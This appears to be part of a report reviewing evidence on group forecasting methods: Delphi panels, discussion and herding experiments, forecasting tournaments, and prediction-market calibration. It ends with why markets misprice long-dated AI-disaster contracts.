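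The 252 participants each answered ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, gave a reason, and then read between 6 and 18 answers with reasons. Two-thirds of those answers always disagreed with the participant's own. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, and neither the size of the simulated panel nor the variety of its arguments affected the net change in accuracy. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, while initial confidence made no detectable difference.

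The experiment is better evidence that people resist changing their answers than that sharing reasons is useless, because its design was harder on Delphi than a real panel would be. In a real panel, someone who agrees with the majority sees mostly support. Here everyone faced a majority that disagreed with them, including the people who were right, and on eight of the ten questions most people were right to begin with. If 70 of 100 answers start out right and five change in each direction, 17% of the wrong answers change but only 7% of the right ones. The roughly equal numbers of good and bad changes therefore imply that people who were wrong gave way more readily, as the explanation predicts. The answers were also yes-or-no, so people couldn't move part of the way, as they could with a probability.

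### Four methods and ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong ran the most direct comparison of the methods. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, most with four to six members. Each group had an hour to answer ten almanac questions, each of which included a related figure as a starting point. For example, one question gave the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 1900, 4.1%, and asked for the share in 2000, which was 12.4%.

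The nominal groups gave private estimates before and after talking. The Delphi groups worked at separate computers for two rounds, and between rounds saw every estimate, its range and any comments. The traders used play money to trade contracts with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price, so nobody had to wait for a trading partner. The final price was the group's answer.

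Before the results were known, eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, predicted how the four methods would rank in accuracy. On average they ranked Delphi first, then markets, nominal groups and meetings. None expected meetings to beat any of the other methods.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Gain over the simple average of earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|
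| Meeting | 7.21 | not measured |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the methods are equally good. Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of meetings, a useful improvement if real, but 11 groups per method are too few to tell. Bolger and colleagues calculated that 60 were needed.

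Counting only statistically significant differences, Delphi beat meetings on two questions, the share of older Americans and the share of overweight children, and lost on none. Nominal groups beat meetings on one question and lost on one, while prediction markets lost on three and won on none. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant differences in 30 comparisons, so the seven found here are probably not all due to chance, though it is harder to say what they have in common.

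The full list of questions in Graefe's (2009) thesis on the same experiment, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, suggests a pattern in the markets' losses. The market software used the figure in each question as the opening price, and on all three questions that markets lost, the right answer was lower. For instance, America's share of world car production opened at its 1950 level of 75.7%, and the answer for 2006 was 23.1%. Novice traders may have been slower to push a price down than up. If so, the losses came from the opening prices and the traders' inexperience, and a better-designed market might avoid them.

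The incentives also differed. Graefe and Armstrong paid traders for outperforming the other people in their own market, but paid the other groups for the whole group's accuracy. Traders who knew something could move the price, but the market gave them no way to explain why.

The Delphi result was the median of the later estimates, while the simple average it was compared with was the mean of the earlier ones. Some of Delphi's 0.54-point gain may therefore come from using the median, which doesn't require a second round. Most of the improvement over individuals came from averaging. Delphi's error was 3.60 points lower than that of its members' own first estimates, and a simple average would have reduced the error by about 3 points.

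The students liked nominal groups best and found markets the hardest to use. They had the most confidence in Delphi's answers and the least in the meetings' answers. Graefe also found that participants overrode the market's answers more often than the other methods' answers, and that this reduced accuracy.

### From almanacs to forecasts

An almanac question tests whether a group can combine bits of general knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether this resembles forecasting. Dalkey thought the two were much alike because predictions in other experiments had spread out and converged in the same way as answers to factual questions, but he wanted better-controlled tests. Graefe and Armstrong cite later work by George Wright and Peter Ayton suggesting that calibration results from general-knowledge questions do not apply to forecasts.

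Structure could also be more valuable outside student groups. Students in these groups have no boss in the room, so deference to superiors, the worst problem with meetings, is mild. Graefe and Armstrong also deliberately chose questions on which no one was likely to have special knowledge. They expect Delphi and similar methods to do better when members know different things, as the members of an AI panel might. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. Real experts may also share errors that students don't, and experiments on students wouldn't reveal them.

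### A market that bet on a Delphi

Graefe and Weinhardt (2008), in *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets*, tried Delphi and prediction markets on real long-term questions. In 2007 a European Union project invited 1,111 experts to a real-time Delphi on the future of media and entertainment, and 288 started the questionnaire. Alongside it, the researchers ran two play-money markets on five of the Delphi's 36 statements, one with 18 active experts and the other with 20 active students. For example, one statement was that more than 20% of all books would be bought in electronic form. Traders bet on whether each statement would come true by 2010, between 2011 and 2020, later or never.

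Graefe and Weinhardt concluded that markets gave results similar to Delphi's and appeared suitable for long-term forecasting. But nobody knew the outcomes, so they compared the markets with the Delphi panel's answers and also based the payouts on those answers. If the panel gave "by 2010" a 25% probability, that contract paid 25. A trader who thought the panel was wrong would have lost money by betting on that belief.

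The rank correlation between market prices and Delphi results was 0.6 for both experts and students, which is only moderate agreement given that the traders had a strong incentive to match the panel. The correlation measures how well traders predicted the panel's answers, so it is not evidence that either method was accurate. The reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues proposed has the same weakness.

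The Delphi figures were not really probabilities either. Each panellist chose the one period they thought most likely, and the researchers treated the spread of choices as a probability distribution. If every panellist thought a statement had a 40% chance of coming true by 2010 and a 60% chance later, nobody would choose 2010, and the Delphi probability for 2010 would be zero.

The 2010 and 2020 deadlines have passed, so it should be possible to score some of these forecasts against events. The statement about electronic books could be scored with only sales figures and an agreed definition of a book. Another statement predicted that most people would be "actively engaged" in entertainment such as interactive television, and someone would first have to decide what counts as active engagement.

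## Experiments on group discussion, calibration and herding

Delphi panels, meetings and markets differ in many ways at once, so comparing whole methods can't show which feature makes a group more accurate. Other experiments have kept the task fixed and changed only what people learn about each other's views. Some showed participants an average or a list of estimates, and others let them talk. The results seem to conflict, partly because some experiments scored individuals and others scored the group's average.

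### Seeing other people's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw the group's mean for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two. They sat in separate cubicles, never spoke, and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth.

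Seeing the others' estimates greatly narrowed the spread of the students' answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. It also left the students more confident than they were after answering questions alone.

A narrower spread can mislead anyone who relies on the range of answers. Suppose five people put the number of murders at 50, 100, 170, 400 and 900, and after seeing each other's answers say 140, 155, 170, 185 and 195. The median is still 170, but the true number, 198, is now outside the range. Lorenz and colleagues measured how well a group's estimates surrounded the true number by counting the estimates below it and the estimates above it, and taking the smaller count. A group of 12 can score at most six, and seeing other people's estimates lowered the score by about one.

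### Objections to Lorenz's reading

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students had individually become more accurate and earned more money, which would give them some reason to feel more confident. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that the students rated their confidence before they learned their earnings. They added that, by the diversity identity, individual error has to fall if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same.

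Both sides are right, because they are considering different people. Seeing the other answers helps a student who wants to know the number of murders. For a government that asks the whole group for advice, it hardly improves the average and makes the range of answers a worse guide to where the truth lies.

The average's error fell slightly, mainly when students saw the mean, so "undermine" is still a strong word for what happened to it. Lorenz and colleagues attributed the fall to a few very high guesses. The mean of all the first estimates for murders was 838, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses, was 174. Students who had guessed low saw a high mean and raised their guesses towards the truth. If most people had guessed too high, the same information would have made the group less accurate. The researchers also had only 24 sets of group answers for each condition,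 so they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

### Hiding forecasts on an earnings site

Using real forecasts, Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a clearer loss of accuracy in the average when people had seen others' forecasts. They studied Estimize, a website where financial analysts, people in other professions and students forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. The site recorded whether users had looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. For 59% of 2,127 earnings announcements, the average forecast of the users who had not looked was more accurate than that of the users who had. Yet the users who had looked were individually more accurate, on average, for 54% of the announcements. Their forecasts were also more alike, which reduced the accuracy of their average more than their better individual accuracy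 raised it.

People might look at others' forecasts mostly when they know little, so in 2015 Da and Huang had the site hide those forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the others' forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the matched ones for 62 of 103 announcements. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, the blind average would do at least this well about 2% of the time.

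In a pilot with 13 companies, blind users made their forecasts, then immediately saw the others and could revise their own. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Individual errors, however, fell after revision for ten of the 13. The two averages differed little, by a median of less than 2% of the error. For Apple, they missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents a share.

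In November 2015 Estimize began hiding forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Over the following year its average forecast beat the Wall Street analysts' average for 64% of stocks, up from 57% for the same stocks before the experiments. Other things about the site may have changed, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Among stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the share rose only from 62% to 67%, which could be chance.

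Da and Huang also found that later forecasters relied heavily on the users whose forecasts others viewed most, although those users' popularity was unrelated to their average accuracy. When these popular users forecast earnings above the consensus while the company's shares were doing badly, the final consensus became less accurate. This looks like herding, with an early mistake by a popular user surviving because later users gave too little weight to their own information.

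### Letting people explain

Lorenz's students could see that someone disagreed with them but not why. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people would learn more from each other than they could from numbers alone if they could talk or if their pay depended on the group. They asked University of Pennsylvania undergraduates 16 questions on subjects such as the US divorce rate and the height of the world's tallest building. Each of the three conditions had between 92 and 96 students.

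In one condition, students gave two estimates on their own. In the other two, students in groups of eight to ten gave a first estimate, saw a table of everyone's answers and confidence ratings, discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds, and then gave a second estimate privately. Gürçay and colleagues paid students in one chat condition for their own accuracy and students in the other for the accuracy of their group's median.

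Students who worked alone did not significantly improve on any question. Those who chatted improved on 12 of the 16, however the researchers paid them, so the incentives probably don't explain Lorenz's result. For the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet), the median error of chatting students paid for their own accuracy fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148, while that of students working alone fell only from 1,770 to 1,673. Under the same payment rule, chatting students earned an average of $4.60 for accuracy, compared with $3.71 for those who worked alone.

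These figures measure individual accuracy, so they don't contradict Lorenz. The students saw both the table of numbers and the chat, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the numbers.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, measured the group's average in an experiment on 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. In groups of five, they then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again privately. The main results come from the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers.

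After short discussions, the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 independent first estimates, even though four groups contain only 20 people. On questions that people did not discuss, averaging their second answers instead of their first reduced error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain.

How the researchers combined the answers mattered as much as the discussion. Agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the same people's first estimates only when the researchers combined answers from three or more groups. Discussion made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors could partly cancel. Averaging the private second estimates of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people from the same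 groups. Overall, the average of the private second estimates was also more accurate than the agreed answers.

Navajas and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but they calculated them by resampling the same audience many times. The groups discussed only four questions, and a follow-up with 100 students, which also favoured the groups, used the same four. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about this crowd and these questions, but much weaker evidence about how often the method would work with other crowds and questions.

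In the follow-up, students rated how much various procedures had contributed to their agreement. Sharing arguments scored 7.7 out of 10, while averaging estimates scored between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. Such self-reports are not always reliable, but the agreed answers were also more accurate than those given by any of seven simple rules, including taking the group's median or its most confident member's answer.

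Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes later work in chatrooms that supports their account. Groups that broke a problem into parts did better than groups that mostly swapped and combined numbers. To estimate how many piano tuners a city has, for example, a group could separately estimate the number of pianos, how often each needs tuning and how many a tuner can do in a year. Teaching groups to work this way was quick and improved their answers.

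### Equal and unequal influence

In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) explain much of the conflict between these results. They reanalysed 2,236 trials from six papers, including the Lorenz and Gürçay experiments. Each trial is one group answering one question. Estimates became more alike in 90% of trials, and the diversity identity implies that this makes individuals more accurate on average unless the group's average gets much worse. People who revised their estimates after discussion, or after seeing others' estimates in a group where everyone had equal influence, were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. A researcher who scores individuals will therefore nearly always find that communication helps.

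The most accurate people also tended to improve, which offers some reassurance to experts who fear that a panel will make their judgments worse. However, Pilgrim and Becker sorted people only roughly by skill.

Whether the group's average improves depends on who influences whom. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, people repeatedly move towards a weighted average of their own view and other people's. The change in the group's mean is then

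change in mean = standard deviation of first answers × inequality of influence × correlation between influence and answers

where inequality of influence is the standard deviation of the members' influence divided by its mean. Take the earlier example of three people who answer 10, 20 and 60 when the truth is 25. If they have equal influence, the inequality is zero and the mean stays at 30. If the person who said 60 has half the influence and the others a quarter each, the change is 21.6 × 0.354 × 0.982 = 7.5, and the group ends up at 37.5. If the person who said 20 has half the influence instead, the group moves to 27.5, which is closer to the truth than the original mean.

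Even a well-informed leader can have too much influence. If everyone adopted the leader's answer of 20, the group would miss by five, as it did with the plain average of 30. Pilgrim and Becker point out that a group's best member may be less accurate than its average, so deferring completely to that person can lose useful information.

In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested the effect of unequal influence in one of the experiments that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed. Participants exchanged only numbers. In equal networks, the same number of people saw each participant's estimates. In centralised networks, a few participants had far more influence than the rest. When a centralised group's average got worse, its members were no more likely to improve than chance would predict. This was true of no other form of communication in the reanalysis.

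In a network whose members are equally connected, the average estimate can improve even if they don't exchange reasons, because accurate people tend to hold on to their answers. This is also the usual explanation for Delphi's gains. Becker therefore concludes in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that groups whose members interact can outperform the pooled judgment of independent individuals.

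### Confidence as a guide to knowledge

People who sound sure often have more influence in a conversation. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied when this helps, using 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams. Participants estimated distances, historical dates, stock prices and other quantities, rated their confidence, talked for a few minutes and then estimated again. They did not have to agree. Silver and colleagues compared the error of each team's average before and after the discussion.

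Silver and Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, that after discussion teams became more confident roughly 90% of the time but more accurate only 55% to 60% of the time. So in at least three out of ten discussions, a team became more confident without becoming more accurate.

A team's confidence calibration, meaning how closely its members' relative confidence matched their relative accuracy, predicted whether discussion would be useful. In the example, if the person who said 20 is the most confident and the person who said 60 is the least, the team has good confidence calibration, and listening to the most confident member will probably help. If the person who said 60 is the most confident, the team has poor confidence calibration, and the discussion will probably pull the average away from the truth. Teams also tended to benefit when their members could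 identify who knew most.

Confidence calibration differs from probability calibration. A team whose members are all overconfident will still score well on confidence calibration if its more accurate members are more confident than the others. A forecaster with well-calibrated probabilities might speak timidly in a meeting and have no influence.

An organiser can't calculate the score for a question about AI catastrophe because the right answer isn't known. The organiser could first ask practice questions with known answers and check whether the more confident panellists do better. This would help only if the practice questions require similar knowledge. Someone who accurately judges their own knowledge of chip supply may still overestimate their knowledge of military strategy.

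### When discussion helps

Private first estimates are a useful safeguard and take little effort to collect, but they don't prevent herding. Lorenz's students made them, and their answers still converged. The main benefit is that the organiser can keep those estimates and average them later. On Estimize, the average of the blind forecasts was usually more accurate than the average after revision, whereas in Buenos Aires the average after discussion was more accurate. An organiser who can't tell in advance which average will be more accurate should record and report both.

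The case for splitting a panel is stronger. If twenty experts meet as one group, a persuasive mistake can spread to all of them, whereas in four separate groups it would have to arise in each one to do as much damage. The Buenos Aires results support using four groups and collecting private estimates at the end instead of a negotiated answer. Splitting the panel won't help with an error that all the experts already share.

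A chair or famous researcher who speaks first can turn an equal group into a centralised one. Under the formula, unequal influence moves the average further, either towards the truth or away from it, depending on how good the dominant person's judgment is.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* tries to reconcile the earlier findings by arguing that the shape of the distribution of first estimates also matters. In Lorenz's data the estimates were heavily skewed. The ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21% of the time, while the geometric mean was closer 77% of the time. A group whose members all moved to the ordinary mean would therefore usually have done worse than one whose members all copied a randomly chosen member. When estimates are roughly symmetric around the truth, the mean is already good, so letting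 one person dominate can do more harm.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model that reproduces an earlier experiment. In the model, whether influence helps depends on the group's initial accuracy and diversity. If most people start wrong in the same direction, learning the common view draws the rest towards the error. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes such a group as perceiving agreement on a value far from the truth.

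Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often skewed, since many people give low probabilities and a few give high ones. With the earlier forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, reporting the mean, 7.0%, might prompt the first two experts to raise their forecasts, while reporting the median, 1%, might prompt the third to lower theirs. The organiser's choice could therefore change the panel's final answer, even though neither number gives the panellists any information about AI.

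Sharing reasons is probably more useful than sharing only numbers, but few experiments isolate the effect of reasons. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics. The Zurich and Buenos Aires experiments differ in group size, time, questions and much else, so comparing them can't show how much reasons help. In Bolger and colleagues' simulated panels, reading reasons produced no net gain.

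Almost all of these experiments used questions whose answers someone could look up. The main exception is earnings forecasts, which forecasters could check against results every quarter, giving them many chances to learn whether their confidence was justified. People who forecast events that have never happened have had no such feedback, so there is less reason to expect their confidence to track their accuracy.

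### AI models in the discussion

An AI model added to a discussion group may not respond to good arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment with human groups of three or four judges and mixed groups in which people and AI models judged together. People corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not. Stronger models may respond better.

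In the model that Pilgrim and Becker use, if one member never changes their answer and everyone else keeps giving it even a little weight, the whole group eventually adopts it. A panel that includes an AI assistant could reduce the risk of adopting the assistant's forecast this way by collecting private estimates before anyone sees the forecast, or by asking the assistant for missing facts or counterarguments instead of a number.

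### Telling learning from herding

Learning and herding both narrow the spread of estimates, so a facilitator should ask each person who changed their estimate why they did. Suppose a panel's estimates of an event's probability narrow from between 2% and 40% to between 8% and 12%. If the person at 40% discovered that they had misread the deadline, and the person at 2% learned of a test result, the panel has learned something. If both say only that they felt out of line with the others, the facilitator should distrust the narrower range and report the original one beside it.

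Several other observations can help:

| Observation | Suggests learning | Suggests herding |
|---|---|---|
| When estimates change | After someone introduces a fact or finds a mistake | As soon as people see the average |
| Who changes most | People who did badly on practice questions | People who disagree with a senior or confident member |
| What happens to confidence | It rises among people who can name new evidence | It rises throughout the group, with no new evidence |
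| What people can explain | The best argument against their new estimate | Only what the rest of the group thinks |

None of these signs is conclusive. A person may learn something and explain it badly, or copy a colleague and invent a good reason afterwards. Disagreement between separate groups is ambiguous too. In Buenos Aires, the groups' answers moved further apart, which improved their combined answer.

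In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Mellers suggested that participants think of at least one reason they might be wrong, hear everyone's estimate and reasons, and change their own estimate only if they trust the reasons for doing so. She and Silver had not yet tested whether these instructions improve accuracy. The third addresses herding most directly, since people who follow it won't change their estimate to match one given without reasons.

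A facilitator with enough panellists can test for copying more directly by randomly choosing half of them to see the others' reasons without the numerical estimates, and showing the other half only the estimates. If the estimates alone produce as much convergence as the reasons do, much of the panel's agreement probably comes from copying. Including a few questions that will resolve within months would show whether the panellists who read reasons became more accurate as well as closer in their estimates.

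## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets on real events

Most of the experiments described so far asked questions whose answers someone already knew. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for a forecasting tournament on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by the end of the year. The Good Judgment Project, which won against four other university groups, also randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working, so its results are unusually good evidence on how group methods compare. Real-money exchanges have since settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, which provide further evidence. Almost all of this evidence concerns events at most months away, and markets have particular trouble with distant events, especially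 extinction.

### How trades become a price

Many exchanges match traders through an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the best offers are 22 cents to buy and 30 cents to sell. The quoted price is that of the last trade, which may be two weeks old. Someone who thinks the chance is 27% would expect to lose money by accepting either offer. They can offer to buy at 25 cents and wait, but if nobody accepts, their estimate doesn't affect the quoted price.

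An automated market maker removes the wait. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known version, which sets its price from the shares it has already sold:

price of Yes = e^(y/b) / [e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)]

Here y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold, and b determines how much money it takes to move the price. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Good Judgment Project, where contracts paid $100 in play money and b was 250. Buying 100 Yes shares in a new market raises the price from $50 to $59.87, at an average cost of about $55 a share. A buyer who thinks the chance is 60% then has little reason to buy more. The operator can lose up to 250 × ln 2 × $100, or about $17,300 in play money, on each question. In a real-money market, that loss would be the cost of keeping a price available when few people want to trade.

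### How a poll becomes a probability

A prediction poll combines people's forecasts with a formula instead of through trading. The Good Judgment Project's formula kept only recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good track records, and then extremised the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, show how much each step contributed. They required 535 traders in an order-book market to state a probability before every order, so they could compare the price with the pooled beliefs of the same people. All Brier scores from this tournament, including those below, use the original scale from 0 to 2, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

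| Forecast, averaged over 113 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| With weights for track record added | 0.217 |
| With extremising added | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Mean of the price and the pooled beliefs | 0.210 |

Each forecaster got a weight between 0.1 and 1 for past accuracy, which was then raised to the fourth power, so a forecaster with a weight of 0.5 counted a sixteenth as much as one with a weight of 1. Extremising squared the odds, so a probability of 70% became 84%.

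Dropping old forecasts and favouring accurate people produced nearly all the improvement. A market does something similar without a formula, because the price comes from the latest trade and people who have been right have more money to bet. The full formula was more accurate than the market price, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the formula's forecast with the price gave a statistically significant improvement over the price alone, so the traders' stated beliefs contained information missing from the price.

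The researchers chose all of these settings using hundreds of resolved questions from earlier seasons, but nobody has a comparable set of resolved questions about AI catastrophes for choosing settings.

### Training and teams

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly divided 1,593 people among nine conditions in the tournament's first year. Some received no training, while others took a 45-minute course in either scenarios (imagining more possible futures and using decision trees) or probability (starting from base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence). Within each of these three groups, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 who could share news and argue on a website.

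The table gives first-year scores for forecasts made in the last week of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In a team | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both courses improved accuracy overall, but probability training helped more than scenario training. Teams had a smaller advantage early on. In the first week of a question, untrained team members scored 0.42 and untrained people working alone scored 0.44. This matters for AI risk because a forecaster asked about 2050 is still at the beginning of the question.

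These are average scores of individuals, which the diversity identity implies are nearly always improved by communication. They don't show that pooling team forecasts beats pooling independent ones. The blog Entropic Thoughts, summarising a later analysis of the project, reports that most of the gain from teams came from reducing random noise. Averaging a large crowd also removes much of that noise, so teams may improve a pooled forecast less than they improve their members' individual forecasts.

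In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) dispute even the individual gains. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so a person could look skilled by picking easy questions or forecasting late. Mellers and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing people within each question and controlling for the date of the first forecast and the number of updates, and the effects of teams and training remained. Random assignment shows that teams and training improved the scores, but not that they made people better at judging the same question on the same day. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers has proposed a joint study with the critics. Asking everyone the same questions on the same dates would do much to settle the dispute.

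In the second year, the project put its 60 best performers into five elite teams, the first superforecasters. They scored 0.07 in the last week of a question, against 0.16 for ordinary teams. Luck alone can't explain this, because lucky people would have fallen back towards the average. But the superforecasters also updated their forecasts more often, making 7.8 per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams, so the comparison can't separate talent from effort or from the benefit of good teammates.

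Good forecasting habits did not help on one question, which asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near the base rate of about 20% and lowered their estimates as quiet months passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Lowering the forecast was reasonable, and a single question proves little, but this one shows how much a rare event can worsen the scores of forecasters who are usually right.

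### Markets against polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues tested pooled forecasts by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to an order-book market, independent polls or team polls. They compared the results on 261 events over two seasons. The market used play money and ranked traders by earnings, while the polls ranked people by Brier score. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams had up to 15 members and the comparison left out superforecasters.

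In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers weighted forecasts by recency and track record and recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20%. The polls' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

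So a company that replaces a market with a plain average of employees' guesses will probably lose accuracy, but one that scores employees' forecasts and uses the scores may gain it. Atanasov suggests one reason is that a market depends on traders knowing when they have an advantage and betting more when they do. But forecasters who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate.

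The comparison was somewhat unfair to markets. The forum post *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* points out that team members could talk to each other while traders had no teams, and that real money might have made the market more accurate. The type of market mattered too. Atanasov and colleagues' 2024 paper reports a randomised comparison on 147 questions from the second of those two seasons, in which an automated market maker scored 0.211 and an order book 0.245. The order book did worst on questions with few traders and early in a question's life, which is also when polls had their largest lead.

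In the fourth season the project ran market-maker markets and team polls side by side, each with ordinary forecasters and with superforecasters.

| 136 questions | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The difference in accuracy between superforecasters and ordinary crowds was clearly statistically significant, even though the ordinary crowds were three times larger, but the difference between markets and polls was not. Extremising the superforecasters' market in the same way as their poll lowered its score to 0.161, nearly equal to the poll's. Every pair of superforecaster teams that Atanasov and colleagues sampled, with 24 to 28 people per pair, beat the whole ordinary poll with its full formula. On this evidence, an organiser should spend more effort on choosing forecasters than on choosing between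 a market and a poll.

Polls may make that choice easier. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one lucky bet can give someone a high rank for the season. However, the very top traders did as well as the top poll forecasters when both later worked in the same poll.

Markets have also had success predicting which scientific findings other laboratories can reproduce. They suit these questions because the traders are researchers who know the field and a new experiment gives the answer within months. In a project that Colin Camerer and colleagues published in 2018, 13 of 21 social science findings from *Nature* and *Science* replicated, or 62%. The average market price beforehand was 63%, and a survey of the same researchers gave almost the same average, 61%. An earlier paper, *Prediction Without Markets* by Goel, Reeves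 and colleagues, compared markets with polls and simple statistical models. It found that markets were only very slightly more accurate than polls at predicting American football games.

### Do prices match frequencies?

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Le estimated how much the log odds implied by prices must be stretched to match actual outcomes. A stretch factor of 1 means good calibration, and a higher factor means prices are too close to 50%.

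On Kalshi, the average factor rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before settlement. Prices of political contracts were the most compressed towards 50 cents. A week before settlement, a political contract priced at 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. More than a month ahead, the political factor was 1.73, at which a price of 10 cents would correspond to a probability of 2.2%. The 2.2% figure ignores any general tilt towards Yes or No, and the estimates are noisy because many contracts depend on the same few events. But the same political pattern appears on Polymarket.

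Political prices were useful despite their poor calibration. They had the largest calibration error of Le's six topics but the best Brier score, 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they separated events that happened from events that didn't so well. A reader who knows about the compression can correct for it.

Dana and colleagues summarise an explanation for this compression that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen offered in 2013. Traders don't want to lock up 90 cents for months to win 10, so they leave favourites too cheap, and they prefer small bets on long shots, which become too expensive. Longer waits make the mispricing worse. Other explanations include a taste for risk and misjudgment of small probabilities, and Le's data can't distinguish among all these explanations.

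Market prices can also be unreliable when an event will resolve soon. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million trades on Kalshi sports contracts and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but sharply miscalibrated close to expiry. Parlays, which pay only if several events all happen, cost more than the prices of the separate events implied, and the excess grew with the number of events.

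Election results look better for markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that every market beat every poll-based model in the national presidential race, and that Kalshi also beat them in the state and Senate races. But the national race is one event, even if researchers score many daily prices, so whoever gave the winner the highest probability scores best. The state results also tend to move together. On control of the House of Representatives, however, a trader who followed the FiveThirtyEight model and bet against Kalshi's price would have made 32 cents per dollar.

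Le's topics do not include AI, and neither Le nor Moshrefi covers Manifold, where people trade with play money, or Metaculus, which runs prediction polls. A good record on football is little evidence of accuracy on AI, so someone quoting an AI probability from any of these sites should look for its record on AI questions that took a similar time to resolve.

### A contract that settles in 2050

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some AI disaster happens by 2050. The true chance is 2%, but the price is 10 cents. A trader who knows this can buy No for 90 cents and get back 98 cents on average. If the contract settled next year, that 8.9% gain would be attractive. Over 24 years it is

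(0.98 / 0.90)^(1/24) − 1 = 0.35% a year.

A bond paying 4% would turn the same 90 cents into $2.31. The trader buys the bond, and the price stays at 10 cents.

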